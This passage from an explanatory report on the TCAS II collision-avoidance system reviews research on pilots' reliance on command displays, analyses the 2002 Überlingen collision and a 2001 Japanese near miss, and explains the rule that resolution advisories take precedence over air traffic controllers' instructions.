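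The evidence for the new wording came mainly from real incidents. Chludzinski's evaluation of version 7.1 was also meant to test whether "level off" made flying safer, but its simulated pilots could not misunderstand the words. It could therefore test the effect of a stronger instruction, but not whether clearer wording would prevent responses in the wrong direction.

### When the command is wrong

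Clearer wording helps only if the command is correct. A pilot who understands and follows a wrong command may do more harm than one who receives no advice.

In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared status and command displays for in-flight icing. They divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. One group had no aid, another had a status display showing where the ice was, and the third had a command display showing how to respond. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator: eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The location matters because recovering from a tailplane stall requires roughly the opposite control movements to recovering from a wing stall, and pilots cannot always see the tailplane. Both displays were correct 70 per cent of the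 time.

Bragg, Sarter and colleagues report that pilots stalled in 30 per cent of cases without an aid, 18 per cent with accurate information and 89 per cent with inaccurate information. Their chart does not separate the two displays. If these rates applied to all approaches, pilots using an aid that was right 70 per cent of the time would stall on about 39 per cent of them (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), which is worse than with no aid.

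Inaccurate information was especially harmful with the command display, and in icing conditions unfamiliar to the pilots. A likely reason is that pilots can follow a command without choosing a response themselves. Pilots who read that there is ice on the tailplane have to choose one, which probably gives them a chance to notice that the aircraft is not behaving as the display implies.

Researchers have interpreted this experiment differently. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be better in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues suggested that a command display may be preferable for an urgent problem such as a stall, even if it is sometimes wrong, and a status display when there is more time or a wrong action would have very severe consequences.

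A possible mid-air collision is urgent, which favors a display that commands, but it is also very dangerous if the crew take the wrong action, which favors one that informs. The choice for TCAS II therefore depends on how often its resolution advisories are wrong and how well crews would do without them.

### Evidence from other experiments

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found a similar trade-off across several kinds of work. The researchers ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation. A system ranked higher if it did more of the work within a stage or took on later stages in the sequence of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The researchers then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1, between the degree of automation and people's performance.

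Across 16 studies, the correlation with performance was +0.51 when the automation worked. Nine studies also measured performance when it failed and people had to do the task by hand, and there the correlation was −0.34. Six studies included both systems that analyse information and systems that choose an action, the same distinction that separates status displays from command displays. In these the correlations were stronger, at +0.68 when the automation worked and −0.90 when it failed. The six include the icing experiment and a 1990 study by Crocoll and Coury, in which students identified aircraft with the help of status information or recommendations.

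These correlations show how consistently performance rose or fell as automation increased, but not by how much. The researchers ranked the results by whether the differences were statistically significant, because few of the original papers reported effect sizes. A TCAS II failure that the crew know about also differs from a wrong RA, because the failure removes a safeguard, whereas obeying a wrong RA may take them into danger. The meta-analysis counted acceptance of incorrect advice under a broader measure, situation awareness, for which the average correlation was −0.29 over 11 studies.

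Some researchers doubt that such findings apply outside the laboratory. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that laboratory data cannot reliably predict how people will perform with complex technical systems, because these differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably. They prefer to build design principles up from observation. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply that work which found no effect of the degree of automation (DOA) had not properly tested the trade-off in the meta-analysis. They call this trade-off the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Three of them had worked on the meta-analysis, so they were defending their own result.

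In an experiment on controlling simulated uncrewed vehicles, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (*Deciphering Automation Transparency*) found that participants made faster and more accurate decisions when the system recommended one. The researchers had expected extra information to help most when there was no recommendation, but it improved decisions only when there was one, even though people without recommendations seemed to examine the information more closely. This counts against a general preference for status displays. However, the result concerns overall performance, and an aid that improves overall performance can still cause serious errors when it is wrong.

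Time pressure makes people rely more on an aid. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants matched faces with help from a simulated facial recognition system. They were most likely to follow the system under the greatest time pressure. It improved their accuracy at every level of time pressure, and most of all at the highest, but when it was wrong, their accuracy fell at every level. Participants were not significantly more likely to accept its errors under greater time pressure, but the system made few errors, so this was a weak test.

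The same experiment found that people using the system were less accurate than the system alone. They sometimes overruled it when it was right, and this lowered their accuracy more than correcting its mistakes raised it. This is an argument for requiring users to comply with a system that outperforms them.

Automated aids do not always help. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy was 88.3 per cent without an aid and 86.3 per cent with one. High time pressure had a larger effect, reducing accuracy from 90.4 to 83.7 per cent. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, participants sorted shapes into categories. Correct cues from an aid helped them with difficult shapes but did not generally make them more efficient.

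The face, luggage and shape experiments are evidence about reliance on machines, but none compared a status display with a command. The icing experiment made that comparison with professional pilots, so it is more relevant to TCAS II. But its pilots met ice on 16 of 20 approaches and repeatedly received wrong information, whereas an airline pilot may fly for years without an RA.

All of these experiments also leave out the benefit of coordination. If two crews with only traffic displays each chose at random to climb or descend, they would choose the same direction half the time.

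## Überlingen: the crew that followed the controller

TCAS II gave two crews opposite commands over Überlingen on 1 July 2002, but both aircraft descended. One was a Boeing 757 cargo flight from Bergamo to Brussels with only its two pilots on board. The other was a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. The aircraft were crossing at right angles at 36,000 feet on a clear, moonless night, in German airspace that Switzerland's air traffic control company managed from Zurich.

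Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, had unusually full evidence. Its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) combines the cockpit voice and flight data recordings with radar and radio recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS unit, which had also stored data from the Boeing's unit. The appendices include a map of both flight paths, reconstructed from radar data, and a second-by-second transcript of the last minute.

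Five people sat in the Tupolev's cockpit. The pilot in the left seat was flying, while an instructor in the right seat supervised him, handled the radio and, in the BFU's view, commanded the flight. A copilot with no assigned duty, a navigator and a flight engineer sat behind them.

### The last 50 seconds

Times are in UTC, two hours behind local time. Where the main report and the appendices differ by a few seconds, the table follows the main report.

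| Time | Seconds left | Boeing 757 | Tupolev 154 | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | TA. The captain is flying alone, because the copilot has just left for the toilet | TA. The instructor and the copilot call out "traffic, traffic" | Has been talking to an Airbus on another frequency |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The captain can hear the controller | The instructor tells the pilot flying to descend, before the controller has finished speaking | Orders the Tupolev down to 35,000 feet, quickly, because of crossing traffic |
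| 21:34:56 | 36 | RA: "descend, descend". The captain disconnects the autopilot two seconds later | RA: "climb, climb", as the pilot flying is pushing the nose down | Finishes the order |
| 21:34:59 | 33 | Starting to descend | The copilot remarks "It says 'climb'". The instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | Descending | The pilot flying has eased the controls back a little. The instructor acknowledges the repeated order at once | Repeats the order |
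| 21:35:10 | 22 | RA: "increase descent". The copilot is back in his seat | Descending at about 1,900 feet a minute | |
| 21:35:13 | 19 | Descending faster | The instructor searches the sky to the right | Reports traffic at two o'clock (it is at ten o'clock), then turns to the Airbus |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | Reports "TCAS descent", 23 seconds after the first RA | Descending at about 2,350 feet a minute | Does not hear the report |
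| 21:35:24 | 8 | Still descending | RA: "increase climb". The copilot again points out the instruction to climb | The radar picture updates and shows the Boeing descending, but he is busy with the Airbus |
| 21:35:30 | 2 | The copilot calls "descend hard" and the captain pushes the controls fully forward | The pilot flying has begun to pull up, and pulls hard in the last second | |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

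TCAS issued a descend RA to the Boeing and a climb RA to the Tupolev because the Boeing was then about 50 feet lower. But the Tupolev also descended, faster at first, and was soon the lower aircraft. The Boeing crew then obeyed "increase descent", which closed the small gap that remained. Eight seconds before the collision, the aircraft were less than 100 feet apart in altitude and descending at almost the same rate. This was the vertical chase described earlier, in which version 7.0 could not issue a reversal.

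### What the controller knew

Two controllers were on the night shift in Zurich. At about 21:15 one of them went to rest in a lounge beyond calling distance, as controllers there had done for years when traffic was light. No written procedure allowed this, but management knew and tolerated it. The remaining controller took over planning and radar for all of Zurich's airspace, along with some of the supervisor's tasks. An assistant stayed with him, but she had no training in controlling aircraft.

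That night technicians were also changing how Zurich divided its upper airspace into sectors. To do this, they switched the radar displays to a fallback mode, which removed the visual warning of converging aircraft. The controller knew that in this mode he had to keep aircraft seven nautical miles apart instead of five, but he did not know that the visual warning was gone. The BFU calculated that the warning would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, leaving him ample time to separate the aircraft before TCAS became involved.

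The technicians had switched off the main telephone lines too, and the backup system had a fault. The controller tried seven times to phone Friedrichshafen airport about a delayed Airbus that was about to land there. Meanwhile, controllers in Karlsruhe saw on their screens that the two aircraft were converging, and they received an automatic alert at 21:33:24. They tried to call Zurich eleven times in little more than a minute but could not get through. They did not broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency because the rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller first.

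The Airbus needed a different frequency and a second radar screen, set to a different scale, so the controller was rolling his chair between two workstations. He had cleared the Boeing to climb to 36,000 feet at 21:26:36. The Tupolev was at that same altitude, about 64 nautical miles from the Boeing, when its crew first called him at 21:30:11. His paper records of the two flights showed no common crossing point, so he could have detected the conflict only by watching the radar. To keep the required separation, he had until 21:33:49 to order the Tupolev to descend, but he gave the order a minute later.

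To the controller, the order seemed to have worked. He saw the Tupolev begin to descend on his screen and turned back to the Airbus. Its crew were calling when the Boeing crew reported their descent, so he missed the report. The equipment did not send RAs to the ground automatically. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds. At 21:35:12 it showed the Boeing at 35,900 feet, within the normal tolerance for level flight, and the next picture came eight seconds before the collision. A separate audible alarm had sounded at 21:35:00, but nobody in the room heard it.

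The BFU doubted that the controller could still have saved the aircraft if he had noticed the Boeing's descent. He would have had a few seconds to work out what was happening, choose one aircraft to redirect and get its crew to respond, without knowing what advisory TCAS had given either crew.

### Why the Boeing crew continued down

The Boeing's captain began to respond within the five seconds that the designers of TCAS II assumed, and the aircraft was descending at 1,500 feet a minute about 12 seconds after the RA. He had practised RAs in a simulator a week before. The BFU concluded that the crew had reacted correctly.

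The Boeing's captain could hear the controller's orders to the Tupolev because both aircraft were on the same frequency. His own RA came during the last second of the first order, while he was doing both pilots' work alone. The copilot was returning to his seat without a headset, so he probably missed the radio calls. Neither pilot seems to have realized from the order and the RA that both aircraft were descending.

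The Boeing crew took 23 seconds to report their RA to the controller, a long time in such an encounter. Company rules required them to report it as soon as practicable. For much of that time the captain was busy flying the manoeuvre, and then the controller and the Tupolev crew were using the frequency. Both Boeing pilots began the call as soon as the frequency was free. They mistakenly gave the number of a flight they flew more often, which the BFU attributed to stress.

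Both crews saw the other aircraft's lights, but seeing them did not help. The BFU calculated that, from the Tupolev, the Boeing would have appeared 2.3 milliradians wide when the RAs came, about a quarter of the width of a full moon. Eight seconds before the collision, it would have appeared 10.4 milliradians wide, slightly wider than the moon. At night each crew could see only lights, with no horizon to judge height against, and an aircraft on a collision course hardly moves across the windscreen. Once it visibly grows, too little time is left to avoid it.

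### Why the Tupolev crew went down

The Tupolev crew had noticed the Boeing on their traffic display more than two minutes before the collision, when it was about 27 nautical miles away. They discussed its position and altitude. Four seconds before the TA, the pilot flying remarked that the display showed an altitude difference of zero. By the time of the TA, the crew probably expected to have to avoid the Boeing.

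The controller's order matched that expectation. It began seven seconds before the RA and ended just as TCAS announced "climb, climb". By then the instructor had told the pilot flying to descend, and the pilot had started to do so. To obey the RA, the crew would have had to trust a synthetic voice that none of them had heard in a real encounter and reverse a manoeuvre that a controller had just ordered.

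The copilot immediately pointed out the contradiction. The instructor replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the copilot asked "descend?". The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the controls, and the descent stopped steepening. He may have been reacting to the RA, but the BFU thought he was more likely just correcting a descent he had begun too sharply. The controller then repeated his order more emphatically because nobody had acknowledged the first one. The instructor acknowledged it immediately, and the discussion ended. A few seconds later the controller told them that the traffic was at 36,000 feet, which was above them by then, giving them another reason to keep descending.

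The navigator meanwhile said the other aircraft would pass beneath them. It was indeed descending, but his remark did not change the decision.

The cockpit hierarchy probably made it harder for the crew to correct the mistake. The instructor was the airline's chief pilot. The copilot, who judged the RA correctly both times, normally sat in the right-hand seat but had no official role on this flight. The BFU described a steep difference in authority within the crew and thought that the instructor could have discouraged the others from objecting by making decisions without consulting them.

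The crew's training had not prepared them for an RA that contradicted the controller. Their course included 40 hours of theory and 8 of practice, but the practice took place in a parked aircraft because the airline had no simulator fitted with TCAS. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights. In the first half of 2002, the pilot flying made 12 flights abroad with TCAS and the instructor made four. According to the airline, neither had ever received an RA. The Boeing pilots had practised RAs in a simulator, but never with a controller giving a contrary order.

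The Tupolev's flight manual made the choice harder. It described visual lookout and correctly following controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument. It listed the response to a climb RA under the heading "recommendation". A list of points for special attention required the crew to make contact with the conflicting traffic before following an RA, but also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an RA. Once the controller had ordered a descent and TCAS a climb, the crew could not comply with everything in the manual. The TCAS manufacturer's guide, which was available in Russian, called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, and a pilot could easily have taken this to mean that the controller came first.

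Seeing that the two commands conflicted was not enough for the crew. The needle on the vertical speed indicator was probably in the red range throughout the last 36 seconds, and at least one man in the cockpit knew what that meant. The crew lacked a clear rule, learned in advance, about which command to follow.

### Immediate and systemic causes

The BFU listed two immediate causes:

- Air traffic control did not notice in time that the aircraft were about to come too close, and ordered the Tupolev down when it could no longer ensure the prescribed separation.
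- The Tupolev crew followed the order to descend and continued to follow it after TCAS had told them to climb.

It then listed three systemic causes:

- Aviation had not integrated TCAS properly. The rules and instructions from ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete, not standardised and partly contradictory.
- The management of the Swiss air traffic control company did not make sure that controllers staffed all open workstations throughout the night.
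- For years, the management tolerated the practice of one controller working while the other rested.

The crew's disobedience is one of the five causes in the lists. Three of the others concern air traffic control in Zurich, and the fourth concerns the instructions that left the crew unsure what to do. If the visual alert had worked, or the second controller had been at his desk, there would probably have been no RA.

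The Zurich centre's written rules, reproduced in the appendices, set conditions for one controller working alone during the day. All radar and communication systems had to be working, the visual alert had to be on, and a supervisor had to check the traffic frequently. None of these conditions was met on the night of the accident, but the rules did not cover night shifts.

### Objections from three states and a review

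Three of the states that took part in the investigation disagreed with parts of the report, and the appendices include their comments. The United States, which also took part, pointed out only editorial mistakes.

Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, wanted more emphasis on the working environment. It thought some findings could be read as blaming individuals for conditions that others had created, and it wanted the systemic causes to include the failure to assess the risks of that night's technical work. It also pointed out that the conclusions left out the Tupolev crew's poor teamwork before the TA, when the crew already had information that a conflict existed.

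Russia defended the Tupolev crew and criticised the Boeing's. It argued that the Tupolev crew could not follow the RA because they were already at 35,500 feet and the controller had told them of traffic above, and that his error about the traffic's direction made a correct decision harder. But the Tupolev's TCAS data show that it was still within about 50 feet of its cruising altitude when the climb RA came, and passed 35,500 feet some 20 seconds later, at about 21:35:17. The traffic report may explain why the crew didn't change their minds later, but it can't explain their initial decision not to follow the RA.

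Russia also argued that the Boeing crew had heard the controller's instructions and the Tupolev crew's reply, and so had a real chance to avoid the collision. Stopping the descent at about 21:35:05 would have saved both aircraft, but the Boeing's captain would have had to disobey his own RA because of a radio exchange he had half heard, without knowing what RA the other crew had or whether they would start to obey it.

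Switzerland proposed a third immediate cause, the Tupolev's descent below the 35,000 feet the controller had assigned. It was still descending at about 1,900 feet a minute as it passed that altitude, and it collided with the Boeing 110 feet lower. If its crew had levelled off exactly at 35,000 feet, the Boeing might have passed just beneath them. But no procedure is designed to separate airliners by 110 feet, and the BFU judged that once both aircraft were descending, the outcome was a matter of chance.

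EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, commissioned a separate assessment from Chris Johnson, a professor in Glasgow. His *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004) compared the report's 19 recommendations with the causes it gave and found that most matched well. By his summary, seven of the 19 concern TCAS, and most of the others concern air traffic control. He thought that the BFU had looked closely at the control room on the night but had said little about how managers should assess the risks of such technical work beforehand. Two of the recommendations, on planning maintenance and on backup telephones, had no clear link to any of the five causes.

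Johnson drew up a longer timeline that began when the controllers came on duty at 17:50, but later decided that even this was too late a starting point because it left out the planning. He also found that the Swiss organisations had missed chances to learn from two earlier near misses with similarities to the accident. The BFU had recorded that in May 2001 the same controller, working alone, had let two aircraft come too close together. The company spoke to him for half an hour, kept no record of the conversation and added a distance scale to the radar screens.

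### If both crews had obeyed, or neither

EUROCONTROL simulated the encounter for the investigators and found that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had accurately followed their first RAs. It also tested a change to the reversal logic that engineers had developed before the accident but not yet introduced. With that change, TCAS would have reversed the Boeing's RA to a climb, and the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing crew had followed it, even with the Tupolev still descending.

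The BFU also concluded that the controller's order, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed at 36,000 feet.

The formula given earlier for the height gained in an RA, together with the recorded altitudes, gives a rough spacing for each combination of choices:

| | Tupolev climbs, as its RA required | Tupolev descends, as the controller ordered |
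|---|---|---|
| **Boeing descends, as its RA required** | About 1,500 feet | Collision |
| **Boeing stays level, ignoring its RA** | About 800 feet | About 1,000 feet |

The first figure is an upper limit, since TCAS would have weakened the RAs once the aircraft had enough spacing. Three of the four combinations are safe. Even if the Tupolev crew had ignored both instructions and stayed level, the Boeing's descent would have left about 800 feet between them. The aircraft collided because both crews followed instructions to descend, and each instruction was safe only if the other aircraft did not descend.

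A uniform rule of "always follow the controller" would not have served aviation as well as "always follow the RA", although the table seems to show that either would have prevented this collision. The controller gave the Boeing crew no order. They had a clearance to fly at 36,000 feet and an RA to descend. If the rule had put controllers first only when they gave a contrary order, the Boeing crew could still have followed their RA, and the aircraft would still have collided. To save them, the rule would have had to forbid pilots from leaving an assigned altitude for any RA, and then TCAS could hardly ever have prevented a collision.

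A rule that puts the RA first avoids this problem. Each crew know their own RA, and the two units have already coordinated, so neither crew need to know what the other has heard on the radio. The BFU's further reason was that TCAS issues an RA only when other means of separation have failed or are about to fail, so a conflicting order comes from the part of the system that is already in trouble. In Zurich that was a single controller with a radar picture up to 12 seconds old, while the Tupolev's TCAS was recalculating every second from data exchanged directly with the Boeing.

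This argument holds only if both crews obey. The Boeing pilots did, and were worse off than if they had never received an RA.

### A warning seventeen months earlier

On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board almost collided off the Japanese coast in daylight. A Boeing 747 was climbing after taking off from Tokyo, and a DC-10 was cruising at 37,000 feet towards the city's other airport. A trainee controller noticed the conflict and meant to tell the DC-10 to descend, but mixed up the flight numbers and told the 747 instead.

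Seconds later, TCAS issued a climb RA to the 747's crew and a descend RA to the DC-10's crew. The 747's captain had already started down on the controller's order and kept descending. The DC-10's crew followed their RA, so both aircraft were descending towards the same point. When they were very close, the 747's captain pushed the nose down steeply and passed underneath. Japan's accident investigators estimated that the aircraft came within about 135 metres of each other. About 100 people on the 747 suffered injuries, most of them minor.

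In both encounters the controller's order came a few seconds before the RA, and the crew had already begun to act on it. The captain in the Japanese case worked for a large international airline, so the Tupolev crew's choice is hard to explain only by Russian training or the wording of one manual. In the Japanese case the controller's order also went to the wrong aircraft, a weakness of following the controller that the table above does not show. The two TCAS units, which do not use flight numbers, had issued correct advisories. The main difference between the encounters was daylight, which gave the 747's captain a last chance to avoid the other aircraft by eye.

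The near-collision received wide publicity, but seventeen months later, on the night of the Überlingen collision, ICAO's procedures still left pilots free to use their best judgement in resolving a traffic conflict. A European leaflet had advised pilots in 1998 to follow the RA if it conflicted with a controller's instruction, but neither Russia nor Bahrain belonged to the body that issued the leaflet. Japan's investigators called on ICAO to make clear that pilots should follow the RA in such a conflict, in a final report published on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

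## The rule that the advisory comes before the controller

On the night of the Überlingen collision, a crew who received an RA and a contrary order from a controller could have found official support for following either one. The BFU compared the texts then in force. ICAO had spread its guidance over several documents, and manufacturers, airlines and national authorities had added theirs.

### What pilots could read in 2002

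| Text | On following an RA | On a conflicting instruction from a controller |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO operating procedures for pilots | RAs "assist" pilots, who keep their best judgement and "full authority" | No guidance on which to follow. A pilot who leaves a clearance because of an RA must return to it afterwards |
| ICAO Annex 10, on equipment | Manoeuvres opposite to an RA "must be avoided" | No guidance |
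| Tupolev flight manual | A recommendation, with the final decision left to the captain, but opposite manoeuvres are prohibited | Correctly following controllers is among the most important means of avoiding collisions |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | Follow it without delay, unless the captain invokes emergency authority | Follow the RA, although TCAS is a "backup" to air traffic control |
| US circular, October 2001 | Respond immediately, unless this is unsafe or the crew definitely have the other aircraft in sight | Controllers will not knowingly contradict an RA |
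| European leaflet, October 1998 | Respond in the right direction within five seconds | Follow the RA |

A pilot who receives an RA can follow it, keep to the existing flight path, or move the other way. ICAO's Annex 10 ruled out moving the other way, while its operating procedures left all three choices to the captain. As long as the controller gave no contrary order, a captain who doubted the RA could satisfy both documents by staying level. But if the controller ordered a descent during a climb RA, staying level would disobey both the controller and TCAS, and descending would go against Annex 10.

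Only the leaflet and the manufacturer's guide told pilots to follow the RA in such a conflict, and neither was legally binding on the two crews. The Tupolev crew's training had used the guide, so they had probably come across the correct instruction.

The BFU considered the warning in Annex 10 clear but badly placed, because that annex consists mainly of technical specifications. It would have put the warning in Annex 2, which contains the rules of the air, or in the operating procedures. Annex 2 allowed pilots to depart from the right-of-way rules in response to an RA, but did not make clear that they should. A 1997 letter from ICAO to governments described the correct response much more plainly, and the BFU thought it partly contradicted both documents.

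### The rule since 2003

On 1 October 2002, three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow RAs regardless of whether a contrary instruction came before, during or after the RA. ICAO amended its operating procedures in 2003. When the BFU published its full report in May 2004, it asked ICAO to make the wording uniform in all its documents, and asked the FAA to have the manufacturer rewrite its guide.

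Under the present ICAO procedures, a pilot who receives an RA must:

- follow it immediately, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft;
- follow it even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction to manoeuvre;
- not manoeuvre in the opposite sense;
- comply promptly if the RA changes;
- deviate no further from the clearance than the RA requires;
- tell the controller about any RA that requires a deviation, as soon as workload permits;
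- return to the clearance promptly when the conflict is over, and tell the controller.

The European Union put the same duties into its common rules of the air through a 2016 regulation, so they bind pilots there directly.

The rule has a weaker legal form in the United States. The federal regulation on clearances, 14 CFR 91.123, allows pilots to deviate from a clearance in response to an RA but does not require them to follow the RA. That instruction comes from the FAA's circular, which is guidance. In a draft of the present circular, the FAA states that the contents lack the force of law, and it "advises" crews to follow RAs, which European pilots are required to do.

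The FAA also gives crews reasons to follow an RA, even if they fear being investigated for leaving their clearance. According to the FAA draft, the agency will not begin enforcement action solely because of a TCAS event if the equipment was working and the crew had completed the approved training and otherwise kept to their clearance. Crews who do not respond to the RA take responsibility for achieving safe separation themselves.

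### When a pilot may refuse

The FAA draft gives stall warnings, windshear warnings and terrain alerts priority over an RA. TCAS does not take these dangers into account when it calculates an RA. According to the draft, crews should also keep track of the terrain while they follow an RA, because many routes and approaches are designed around high ground.

Difficulty alone does not excuse a crew from following an advisory. EUROCONTROL warns crews flying at their maximum altitude not to assume that they cannot climb, because they can trade speed for height. If a stall warning then sounds, they respond to that instead. If a turn prevents the aircraft from reaching the required vertical speed, the crew should level the wings. A crew that cannot follow the advisory at all must still not manoeuvre in the direction opposite to it.

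The US and ICAO rules differ on whether a crew who can see the other aircraft may disregard the RA. The FAA draft allows this if the crew are certain that they are looking at the right aircraft, that it is not a collision hazard, and that nothing else complicates the situation. ICAO makes no such exception. EUROCONTROL stresses that the duty to follow the RA applies in all weather and all classes of airspace, because a pilot has little chance of knowing in the moment whether the aircraft in sight is the one that triggered the RA.

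ICAO's version is easier to defend, because a crew who took the FAA's own cautions seriously could rarely use its exception. The FAA warns that height is hard to judge by eye at cruising altitude, as it was over Überlingen, and that the other aircraft may be about to manoeuvre in response to its own RA.

### What the controller must stop doing

Suppose a crew cruising at 33,000 feet receive a climb RA. They climb and, as soon as they can, tell the controller "TCAS RA". From then on the controller must not try to change their flight path, but may give them information about other traffic, and must do so if they ask. If a controller who has not heard the report tells them to descend, they reply "unable, TCAS RA". When the encounter is over, they report "clear of conflict" and say they are returning to 33,000 feet.

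In 2002 pilots reported "TCAS climb" or "TCAS descent", as the Boeing crew did. The first call is now "TCAS RA", which does not include the direction of the manoeuvre, but the controller can stop giving instructions without knowing it.

Under ICAO's procedures for controllers, which EUROCONTROL reproduces, the controller stops being responsible for separating an aircraft when it leaves its clearance to follow an RA or when the pilot reports an RA. In 2002, only leaving the clearance ended this responsibility. The change applies only to separation from aircraft that the manoeuvre directly affects, and the controller remains responsible for the rest of the traffic.

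The controller becomes responsible for the aircraft again on acknowledging the crew's report that they are back on their clearance. If the crew are still returning to it, the controller can issue a different clearance, and becomes responsible again when the crew acknowledge it. The controller may have lost responsibility for an aircraft some time before learning of the RA.

The American version differs in detail. In the FAA draft, the controller's responsibility ends when a crew who have reported an RA begin to manoeuvre, though the controller may keep giving instructions that do not contradict the RA. The responsibility resumes when the crew are back at their assigned altitude, or when the aircraft has its normal separation again and the crew have either reported that the manoeuvre is complete or carried out a new clearance.

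Outside these encounters, ICAO requires controllers to separate TCAS-equipped aircraft exactly as they would separate unequipped ones, so that they do not accept a smaller gap because TCAS might catch a mistake.

EUROCONTROL recommends that a controller who sees two aircraft dangerously close, and has heard no report of an RA, order a turn instead of a climb or descent. A turn cannot contradict an RA, which is always vertical, although a crew busy following the RA may be unable to turn as well. If the Zurich controller had told the Tupolev crew to turn instead of descend, they would not have received contradictory instructions.

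US procedures for some approaches to closely spaced parallel runways divide the two instructions in the same way. If a controller breaks off an approach during an RA, the crew turn as the controller orders and climb or descend as TCAS instructs.

### The captain's final authority

ICAO kept the captain's authority when it added the duty to follow RAs. The operating procedures still include the clause on best judgement and full authority, now next to the list of duties. Annex 2 still makes the captain responsible for taking whatever action "will best avert collision", including manoeuvres based on RAs. The FAA draft likewise states that collision avoidance systems do not reduce the crew's responsibility or authority.

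The clause and the duty are compatible if the captain's judgement is used only to decide whether the safety exception applies. A captain could then refuse the RA because the aircraft is close to a stall, but not because the controller seems to have a better plan. The clause alone does not require this reading, so a captain who wanted more freedom could still cite it.

The BFU accepted in principle that the captain should have the last word. It doubted that the principle was of any practical use after an RA, because the pilot then has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". Its argument for allowing only one response runs as follows:

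1. TCAS can announce and display a manoeuvre, but in most aircraft it needs the pilot to fly it. It therefore works only if pilots have clear, obligatory procedures.
2. Checking the RA with the controller or against other instruments uses up the time needed for the manoeuvre.
3. The crew of the other aircraft may be following a complementary RA, so the system makes sense only if crews everywhere comply.
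4. Pilots must therefore comply without delay and then report to the controller.

The BFU criticised a German regulation that described RAs as "recommendations". Pilots could read one of its sentences either as a duty to put the RA above the right-of-way rules or as permission to depart from both the RA and the rules.

A defender of the captain's authority could accept the first three steps and still reject the fourth, because nobody can list in advance every way an RA might be wrong. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it can miscalculate if another aircraft reports a false altitude. An airliner carries only one unit, so the crew cannot check its output against a second.

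The Boeing over Überlingen is the best example for this view, since its captain could have saved both aircraft by breaking the rule and stopping his descent in time. Captains also answer for everyone on board, and it seems unfair to hold them responsible for an outcome while forbidding them to choose the action. On this view, there should be a strong presumption in favour of following an RA, but the captain may override it for any good reason.

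Captains who were free to reject RAs would have to recognise the wrong ones within seconds, and sound ones can look wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one RA in 1,000 is dangerous to follow, and that captains reject half of the dangerous RAs but also one in 100 of the sound ones. In 10,000 RAs they would avoid five dangerous manoeuvres and reject about 100 sound RAs. Letting captains choose would reduce the total danger only if rejecting a sound RA were, on average, less than a twentieth as dangerous as following a bad one.

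That might be true if the captains who rejected an RA stayed on their flight path. EUROCONTROL reports that most RAs occur within 2,000 feet of the altitude at which an aircraft is about to level off, and many of these encounters would have ended safely anyway. The claim is much less likely to hold for captains who manoeuvre against the RA, since they may remove the spacing that the other crew are creating. The case for forbidding opposite manoeuvres is therefore stronger than the case for requiring compliance every time.

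The captain's choice also affects people in the other aircraft, because the two TCAS units have coordinated their RAs. EUROCONTROL notes that a crew who ignore an RA can leave the other aircraft less protected than if the crew's own aircraft had no TCAS. A captain's authority over one aircraft does not obviously extend to exposing another to this risk.

Captains who expect to be unable to follow RAs, for example after an engine failure, can switch TCAS to a mode that gives only traffic advisories. Other units then treat the aircraft as unequipped and remain free to choose either direction. This is safer than leaving RAs switched on and not following them, and the FAA draft recommends it. The captain keeps some discretion but has to decide before an RA occurs.

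The complaint about responsibility is weaker than it first seems, at least in the United States. A captain there can still refuse an RA but is then responsible for separation, while one who complies has the FAA's assurance about enforcement. The remaining disagreement is about how often captains could correctly identify a bad RA, which depends on how often RAs are bad and how pilots behave when they receive one.

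### Telling the controller

A pilot who knows the priority rule can resolve a contradiction between an RA and a controller's instruction, but the controller may not know that the contradiction exists. In the Überlingen collision, the controller never heard the Boeing crew report their RA. The BFU therefore recommended that ICAO start developing a way to send RAs to controllers automatically, known as RA downlink.

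The necessary messages already exist. EUROCONTROL explains that when an RA appears in the cockpit, the TCAS unit broadcasts it on 1030 MHz. Newer equipment repeats it every second and older equipment every eight seconds. The aircraft's transponder also includes the RA in its replies to Mode S ground radars, which usually receive it within one rotation of the antenna. Both messages continue for 18 seconds after the RA ends, with a marker showing that it is over. The equipment already had this function in 2002, but nobody had put it into use for controllers.

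Zurich's radar display refreshed at about 21:35:00 and 21:35:12. An RA issued at 21:34:56 and sent through the radar would probably have appeared at one of those times. If it had appeared at the first, the controller could have seen it just before he repeated his order to the Tupolev at 21:35:03. If it had appeared at the second, he would have had 20 seconds to withdraw the order before the collision. But he was working at two screens and had missed an audible alarm, so he might have missed this warning as well.

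In 2021 EUROCONTROL counted only a few air traffic service providers that showed RAs to controllers, and ICAO had published no procedures for using the displayed RAs. Pilots in those providers' airspace must still report RAs by radio.

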